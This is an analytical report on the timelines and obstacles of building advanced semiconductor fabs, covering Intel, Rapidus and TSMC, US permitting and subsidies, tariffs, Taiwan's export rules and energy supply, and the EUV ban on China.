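Intel broke ground on its Arizona fab in September 2021 and reached volume production about four years later. This is the best evidence so far for how long an experienced company needs to build a fab for this generation in the United States. Intel developed the process in Oregon at the same time and was about a year late.

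The Ohio fab, by contrast, will take eight or nine years from announcement to production if it opens in 2030 or 2031. Intel slowed the work to save money and wait for demand, so the Ohio schedule is weak evidence of how fast a company can build if it wants to. But it shows that buyers cannot rely on an announced fab to open on time. Samsung planned to make four- or five-nanometre-class chips at Taylor and later switched to two-nanometre ones. It already had experience with that process, having begun making two-nanometre chips in South Korea in 2025.

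Rapidus had no manufacturing experience. Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to bring advanced chip production back to Japan, and the government has promised $15 billion in support, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). Rapidus based its process on research by IBM, which had shown a two-nanometre test chip in 2021.

Construction went quickly. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026), started its pilot line in April 2025. That took 19 months, about as long as an established company needs in Taiwan. In July 2025 Rapidus showed that its transistors worked.

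Getting from transistors to chips has been much slower. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Rapidus missed a goal of making working SRAM cells by summer 2026 and was fighting contamination in its cleanroom. Rapidus said its research was confidential and kept to its production date, which by then was between October 2027 and March 2028.

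In December Rapidus postponed some of its advanced chips to the year ending in March 2029 or later. It blamed increasingly complex demands from customers, according to UA.News' *Rapidus delays mass production of some advanced chips until 2029*. UDN's *Rapidus出師不利？*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, also mentions technical problems. Both explanations may be true, but the postponed chips include those for AI, and a company that could already make reliable memory would have found it easier to meet new demands.

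A proven process saves a lot of time, as a comparison with TSMC shows. TSMC expects to go from installing tools to volume production in under a year at its second Arizona fab. Rapidus will need at least two and a half years from starting its pilot line to selling its first standard chips, and three or more to selling AI chips. TSMC had a large memory chip working on its A14 process in July 2026, at least 17 months before it plans to start volume production. Rapidus had reportedly not yet shown working memory cells in November 2026, 11 months before the earliest date for its standard chips.

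Rapidus also needs customers, who want to see a working process before they commit to designing chips for it. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Rapidus had 60 potential customers in July 2026, but none had committed to buying in volume. An executive at one potential customer told Reuters, in an interview carried by Khaleej Times, that the executive's company could not go back to TSMC if Rapidus failed. Because chips take time to design, a customer that waits until late 2027 to decide would have none to sell until late 2028 at the earliest.

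### Whether a fab takes a decade

| Case | Decision to volume production | Decision to full output | Start of process research to volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC repeats a fab in Taiwan | 2–3 years | 3–5 years | 6–7 years for N2 |
| TSMC builds abroad | 4–5½ years | 5–7½ years | 9–10 years for N2 in Arizona |
| A company new to the node | 5–6 years for standard chips, about 6 or more for AI chips | 7–8 years or more for AI chips | At least 7 years, from IBM's test chip |

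(The third row is based on Rapidus alone and assumes no further delays. For the fabs abroad and Rapidus, the count starts at the public announcement or the founding of the company, so the real decision came somewhat earlier.)

TSMC needs five years or less to add a two-nanometre fab in Taiwan, because the process already exists, the builders know the plans, and a new building can share a site with older ones. Even an entirely new node takes seven years by Wei's figure, which is well short of a decade.

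TSMC takes less than a decade to build a fab abroad, but about a decade to get from the start of research to production in America. That longer timeline matters more to a government that wants the newest chips made on its own soil than to an AI developer, who can buy the same chips from Taiwan.

A decade is most plausible for a newcomer. Rapidus would reach full output of AI chips in 2029 or 2030 if production begins in 2028 and the ramp takes as long as TSMC's usually do. Another two-year delay would bring the total to about ten years. Rapidus is only one example, though, and it took on an unusually hard task by starting with the newest node.

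Money speeds things up less than a newcomer might hope. When an analyst asked about Terafab, a chip-making project that Elon Musk had announced, Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts". He later said that choosing a chip maker isn't like buying milk, where a customer can go to the next shop, because a chip customer has to learn the process, make test chips and wait for capacity, which he said takes about five years. By October TSMC had sent a team to Texas to look at possible sites, according to UDN, and was in talks with Terafab.

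## Political obstacles to building chip factories

A fab needs permits from several authorities at once, though no regulator has to approve its design before construction, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for a reactor. Fabs also increasingly depend on governments, which subsidise them, tax imported chips and decide who can buy chipmaking machines. Permits alone can cause considerable delay. According to Exyte, an American fab spends eight months longer in preparation than a Taiwanese one.

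### The permits an American fab needs

The table draws mainly on VerWey's account of the American rules.

| Permit or review | Who decides | How it can delay work | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | State or local agency, with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checking | Construction has to wait for it, up to 12–18 months for some large projects | People who breathe the air nearby |
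| Filling wetlands or streams | Army Corps of Engineers or a state regulator | Crews cannot level that part of the site | Flood protection, clean water, wildlife |
| Storm water | EPA or the state | The company must file a plan before digging | Rivers, from mud and spilled chemicals |
| Rare species and historic sites | Interior Department | Officials must be consulted before construction | Habitats and old buildings |
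| Chemicals and hazardous waste | EPA and the state | Seldom delays the building, but can restrict a chemical the process needs | Workers and groundwater |
| Federal environmental review | The agency that pays for or licenses the project | 4.5 years on average for a full study | The public's right to know the effects in advance |
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | A vote or an inspection can stop work at any stage | Neighbours and firefighters |

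The waits for different permits overlap, so work can start once the slowest permit is granted. When Samsung wanted to expand its fab in Austin in 2014, the Army Corps of Engineers, the state and the city all reviewed the plans at the same time.

Air permits can delay work at a fab even after it opens, because engineers keep changing its machines and chemicals. Intel avoided this in Aloha, Oregon, with a flexible permit that limited the fab's total emissions. Intel could then make 150 to 200 changes without seeking approval for each one, which saved hundreds of working days. This reform looks easy to copy, since the limit on pollution stays in place.

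The rules exist because fabs use toxic solvents, strong acids and gases that warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does. Early chip makers in Silicon Valley let solvents leak into the groundwater, and Santa Clara County still has more entries on the federal list of the worst toxic waste sites than any other American county.

### The 2024 exemption

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they carry out, fund or license. A company that builds a fab with its own money can often avoid this review. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered chip makers $39 billion in grants, but taking the money could make a private fab subject to NEPA review.

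Senator Mark Kelly's office complained in *Building Chips in America Act One Pager* (2024) that the environmental review requirement applied even to fabs that already had their permits and were under construction. In a Senate speech published by Vote Smart, Kelly warned that builders in Phoenix might have to stop work for a second review. Full environmental studies took an average of 4.5 years, based on 1,276 filed between 2010 and 2018. Many projects need only a shorter assessment, so that average is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

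Congress removed most of this risk in October 2024. U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024) exempts a subsidised fab from NEPA if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Work on the project began by the end of 2024.
- The federal aid is a loan or a loan guarantee.
- Grants cover no more than 10 per cent of the project's cost.

A separate provision exempts many expansions of existing sites from detailed review, unless they more than double the developed land or supporting infrastructure. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House passed it by 257 votes to 125, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Federally funded US chip fabs to be exempt from NEPA environmental reviews*.

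TSMC's grant of $6.6 billion was 10.2 per cent of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona, just over the limit. But TSMC had been building there since 2021, so the project appears to qualify because of its starting date.

The law leaves every other permit requirement in place. Members of Congress pointed out in a letter, also published by Vote Smart, that fabs must still obey the Clean Air, Clean Water and Endangered Species Acts. A fab that needs a NEPA review for another reason, such as a permit to fill wetlands, must still complete one. Micron announced a large memory site near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 and did not break ground until January 2026. It had to fill wetlands and pass a state environmental review. The 2024 law therefore prevented a new delay for projects like TSMC's, but did little to shorten existing delays for companies building on undeveloped land.

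### Permits and workers in Arizona

TSMC had difficulties in Phoenix partly because the rules for its fab had not been written yet. The city had never had a fab like it, and Intel's plants, less than an hour away, are in another city's jurisdiction. TSMC spent about $35 million on specialists who helped local officials draft some 18,000 rules, its chief executive C.C. Wei says in Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*. United Integrated Services (UIS), a Taiwanese company that builds fabs for TSMC, expected an electrical inspection of one small area to take a day, but it took three months because the inspectors and the builders were both working out what to check.

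The money was trivial for TSMC. A city has to write such rules only once, so later fabs there should lose less time. They will still be at some disadvantage. Patel and colleagues estimate that permitting takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the law sets a maximum time for some approvals.

The labour dispute began in 2023, when TSMC blamed a delay on a shortage of workers who could install its machines. It wanted to bring in several hundred experienced technicians from Taiwan. A local pipefitters' union asked Congress to refuse their visas, arguing that TSMC was using the delay as an excuse to hire cheaper foreign workers. TSMC replied that the technicians would stay only for a limited time and would not replace Americans. Unions also accused the company of poor safety on site.

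TSMC and Arizona's building unions both had a point. The state had skilled pipefitters, many with experience at Intel, but few of them knew how TSMC lays out a fab. In December 2023, the two sides reached an agreement on training, safety and local hiring that still allowed foreign specialists. The fab began volume production within its original target year, so the dispute caused little delay. Former employees have since sued TSMC, alleging that it favours Taiwanese staff.

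The experience has spread since then, and nearly all of UIS's 380 employees in Arizona are local hires. Visas remain a political risk. In September 2025, immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery factory under construction in Georgia. The detentions drew the attention of other foreign companies with specialists on American sites.

A shortage of workers may become a bigger problem than disputes between them. TSMC's site now employs 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers, and the government expects it to need another 40,000 over four years, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*. Many will be electricians and pipefitters, whom data centres and power plants also need. GlobalFoundries has promised a project labour agreement for its new fab in Malta, New York (The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries Breaks Ground on $10 Billion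 Malta Fab*). Such agreements are contracts with unions that set pay and conditions before work begins. They usually rule out strikes, but they can raise wages.

### Subsidies under Biden and Trump

The Biden administration negotiated a separate award with each company and paid it out as the company met construction targets. This protected taxpayers but took time. TSMC's final award, which included up to $5 billion in loans, came in November 2024, more than two years after the CHIPS Act became law.

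The grants were smaller than the tax relief. The same law let companies deduct 25 per cent of their spending on fabs and machines from their tax bills. On $65 billion of spending, that would be about $16 billion if all of it qualified. In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent but still required construction to begin by the end of 2026. Companies therefore have good reason to start construction early, even if they do not need the building soon.

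President Trump called the CHIPS Act a "horrible" law, yet he kept much of its spending and asked for shares in return. In August 2025, the government took about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly grant money that Intel had not yet received. The deal freed Intel from many of its building targets. That helped the company, which was short of cash, but weakened the link between public money and new fabs. In October 2026, Trump announced another $955 million for chip technologies alongside two new fabs in Malta, and boasted that his government was the first to turn grants into money for America (Sözcü's *Trump'tan Japonya hamlesi*).

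### Tariffs

Trump prefers to make imports more expensive. His Commerce Department found that the United States fully makes only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). In January 2026 he put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow range of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200.

Chips for large American AI data centres, defined as those that need more than 100 MW of new power, are exempt from the US semiconductor tariff. So are chips for repairs, research, start-ups and several other uses listed in Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that, as a result, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half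 of 2026.

The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep it, but had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). A trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta estimates that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. Its members would pay much of the tariff, so they have an interest in a high estimate, but the cost would still be large. If chips account for $30 billion to $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, a 25 per cent tariff on all of them would add $7.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Spread over five years, that is more than twice what a doubling of the electricity price would add.

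These were the terms at the end of November 2026:

| Measure | Status | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff on certain AI chips | In force since 15 January 2026 | 25 per cent, with data centres exempt |
| Tariff on certain Taiwanese goods | In force since 24 July 2026 | 10 per cent |
| Tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers and solar panels | Due to start on 4 December 2026 | 15 per cent, with exemptions for chip companies that invest in the United States |
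| New tariffs on 14 economies, including Taiwan | Proposed, with a final decision due by 11 March 2027 | Up to 35 per cent, but chips, servers and most chip-making machines are exempt |
| Wider chip tariff | Threatened, no general rate published | For Taiwan, nothing within a quota and at most 15 per cent beyond it |

(The 10 per cent duty comes from Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026), the polysilicon terms from Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*, the proposed tariffs from Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, and Taiwan's quota terms from UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.)

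Taiwan got its quota in January 2026, when its companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States and its government offered at least as much in credit guarantees (Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026)). While a company is building an American fab, it can import 2.5 times the fab's planned output without paying the wider tariff. Once the fab is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times. A company building a fab designed to make 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import 50,000 a month during construction, then import 30,000 and make 20,000 in America. Its total supply would stay the same, so the lower quota gives it no reason to delay finishing the fab.

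Trump credits tariffs for the new fabs and predicts that America will soon have "close to 50 per cent of the chip business" (Sentinel Assam, *US President Donald Trump unveils Major US Chip Investments*). He deserves only part of the credit, because TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and had raised its plans to $65 billion before he returned to office. It has added $200 billion since, but The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026) also points to AI demand and worries about Taiwan. The wider tariff has not taken effect, so only the threat of it can have influenced TSMC. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that companies committed to American production would be exempt, so a company could protect itself just by pledging to invest (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Trump is due to break ground on the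 next phase in Phoenix on 4 December (Cirrone, 2026, *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*).

### What Taiwan lets TSMC build abroad

Taiwan's government wants TSMC's newest process to stay in Taiwan. In 2025 it confirmed a rule that the company's overseas factories may only use technology at least one generation behind its best. The government can also reject or revoke investments abroad that threaten national security or the economy. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* notes that the largest fine is only about $308,000, so the power to revoke an investment is the stronger deterrent.

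Taiwan has both economic and military reasons to keep the most advanced chipmaking at home. Chips make up about 15 per cent of its economy. Many Taiwanese also believe that the industry acts as a "silicon shield", because China, which claims the island, would hesitate to attack a source of chips it needs, and other countries would have a reason to defend it. Those countries would have less reason to defend Taiwan if TSMC could make its best chips in Arizona.

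The rule hardly slows TSMC at present, because the company starts each new process in Taiwan anyway. Its two-nanometre fab in Arizona should open in 2028 or 2029, and A14, the next generation, is due to enter production in 2028. In March 2026, when three-nanometre chips were no longer the newest, Taiwan's government let TSMC make them in Japan, where it had previously approved only six- to 12-nanometre chips (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*).

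Taiwanese officials have discussed a stricter rule requiring a gap of two generations, which would keep two-nanometre production out of Arizona until the successor to A14 is ready. At TSMC's recent pace of one generation every three years, that would be about 2031.

Taiwan's opposition Kuomintang party has proposed that parliament approve each transfer of advanced technology and limit production abroad. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, objects that companies would then move their research overseas to use the results freely, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. He has a point in the long run, but TSMC's research staff could not move quickly, since 87 per cent of its employees work in Taiwan.

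### Taiwan's electricity and water

Taiwan closed its last working reactor, Maanshan 2, in May 2025 under a policy of becoming a "nuclear-free homeland". Roughly half of its electricity now comes from gas, which arrives by ship, and the island can store less than two weeks' supply. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that, after war in the Middle East drove up prices, the state power company, Taipower, had paid over $2 billion more for gas by the end of August 2026 than it would have at prewar prices. Business groups want the reactors restarted.

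On 28 November 2026, about 62 per cent of Taiwanese voters backed nuclear power, and the 7.4 million votes in favour exceeded the required five million, according to Eurasia Review's *Taiwan Votes In Favor Of Return To Nuclear Energy*. An August 2025 vote on restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant had also won a majority but failed because turnout was too low. The new result does not repeal the existing law or restart any plant, and the cabinet responded by promising to speed up renewable energy.

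Maanshan's two reactors stopped when their 40-year licences expired, and parliament has since changed the law to allow extensions (World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026)). The regulator approved Taipower's initial restart plan in September 2026, but the company must still inspect the equipment and show that it can withstand earthquakes. Kung gives 2028 as the earliest restart date. Campaigners think the inspections alone may take two to five years, and they dispute the environment ministry's view that the plant needs no environmental assessment (UA.News' *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan*), a dispute that could end up in court.

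Even a quick restart would give limited relief. The two reactors have a capacity of about 1.9 GW and could supply around 5 per cent of Taiwan's electricity. The government expects demand to grow by 2.5 per cent a year until 2035, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Nuclear Vote Puts Demand Debate Alongside Maanshan Safety Review* (2026), so two years of growth would use up the reactors' output.

Water has been a more immediate threat to the fabs. In 2021, during a record drought, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to keep supplying chip makers. The fabs kept running, but farmers lost their crops. TSMC then planned its own water storage and treatment plants. Officials will probably favour the fabs again in the next shortage of water or power, which protects AI's chip supply as long as other Taiwanese accept it.

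### The ban on EUV tools for China

ASML has never shipped an EUV tool to mainland China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let a licence for one Chinese customer lapse in 2019, and it has since restricted ASML's better immersion machines too. The aim is to keep China from making advanced chips for weapons and AI.

As long as ASML can sell every tool it makes, the ban on sales to China does not reduce the total number of tools. If Chinese companies could buy a fifth of the roughly 85 tools planned for 2027, other chip makers would get 17 fewer. At three and a half tools per gigawatt, those 17 can make chips for about 5 GW of AI data centres a year. The ban therefore eases the tool shortage for American AI developers.

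Over a longer period it may have made the shortage worse. In some years since 2019, ASML was not sold out, and large Chinese orders would probably have persuaded the company and Zeiss, its mirror supplier, to expand sooner. Nobody can say how many more tools this would have added by now.

China gets fewer chips from its machines because, without EUV, chip makers have to print the finest layers in several exposures, which takes more machine time and spoils more chips. Chinese engineers were reportedly testing a prototype EUV machine by late 2025. If it eventually works in a factory, the export ban will have helped create a second supplier of EUV machines, though probably too late to matter before 2030.

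In November 2026 TSMC suspended some Chinese orders after a newer American rule restricted Chinese designers' access to TSMC's advanced processes without individual licences. These designers will generally have to use 28- or 40-nanometre processes, according to trend's *TSMC setzt Aufträge für China-Chips aus*, while most leading AI chips use seven nanometres or less. TSMC can sell the wafers they would have bought to other customers. Taiwan also plans to make it a crime to send restricted AI hardware to China (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*).

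### Whether to spread the fabs out

More than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity is in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues estimate that eight of the world's ten largest companies get roughly $700 billion of their combined $2 trillion in revenue from hardware that needs TSMC's chips. A war or blockade could stop most of that revenue. Earthquakes are a weaker argument for building factories elsewhere. The January 2025 earthquake in Tainan cost TSMC about $160 million, which it could easily afford.

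Fabs elsewhere are a form of insurance, and their extra cost is worth paying if

$$p > \frac{c}{s \times L \times D}$$

Here *p* is the chance each year of losing Taiwan's fabs, *c* the extra yearly cost of building elsewhere, *L* the yearly loss without Taiwan's fabs, *D* the number of years the loss would last, and *s* the share of the loss that the new fabs would prevent. Suppose *c* is $10 billion, *L* is $700 billion and *D* is three years. If the new fabs prevent 30 per cent of the loss, they are worth the money when the risk is above 1.6 per cent a year. If they prevent only 10 per cent, the risk must be above 4.8 per cent a year.

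At present the lower share is more realistic. Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no factory in Arizona. Kuang Ming, which makes all the sulphuric acid for TSMC's most advanced chips, only stores acid there, in another firm's warehouses. An American fab cut off from Taiwan might run out of chemicals while it still had orders to fill. Even a finished chemical plant can need up to a year of extra tests before chipmakers will use its product. Governments that want this insurance therefore have to move suppliers as well as fabs.

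TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility". He recalled that profit margins at WaferTech, TSMC's first American fab, stayed 20 to 25 per cent lower than in Taiwan on the same products. TSMC can get almost anything it needs within an hour in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relies on an outside company for gases. An outage at the supplier sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers.

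Higher costs matter to TSMC's shareholders but have little effect on AI developers. If a three-nanometre wafer costs $20,000, the 55,000 wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubin chips cost $1.1 billion. Raising the wafer price by a third would add less than $400 million to the cost of a $50 billion data centre.

Delays matter more during a shortage. If a fab making 20,000 wafers a month opens 19 months later because it is in America, the world loses 380,000 wafers, enough for about 7 GW. But that assumes TSMC would otherwise have built the same fab in Taiwan with the same machines and engineers. The head of UIS's American business says Taiwan is running short of land, electricity and talent. If he is right, fabs abroad will add to the world's total instead of replacing Taiwanese ones.

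In October 2026 TSMC had 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in progress in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. TSMC has not yet committed to the proposed Texas site, which would open at least a generation behind Taiwan if it started with two-nanometre chips. A local tax break worth $354 million would cover less than 2 per cent of the site's cost.
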